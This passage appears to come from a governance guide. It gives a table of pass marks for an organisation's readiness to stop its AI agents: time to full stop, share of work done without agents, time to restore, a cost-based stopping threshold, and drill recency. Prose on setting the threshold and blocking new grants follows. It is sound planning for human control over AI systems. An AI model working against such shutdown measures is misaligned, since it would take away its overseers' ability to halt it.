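| Time to full stop | Gate closed within a minute, and proof within a day that the bank and the ten largest suppliers refuse the old authority | The last drill, timed from the order to stop |
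| Share of work carried without agents | 70% of normal margin, and every urgent hospital order | The worst of the last four drills |
| Time to restore | 20 days | Timed trials of each stage |
| Stopping threshold | 6% | Exit cost, using the measured figures, divided by $20 million |
| Last unannounced drill | Within the past six months | The drill log |

The threshold should appear alongside the assumed harm, because the same exit cost would give a threshold of 30% for a $4 million harm. A slow stop also raises the threshold, because it prevents less of the harm.

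Missing one pass mark should block new grants even if the other four figures are good. For instance, if the last unannounced drill was 14 months ago, the share of work in the second row may depend on buyers who have since left.
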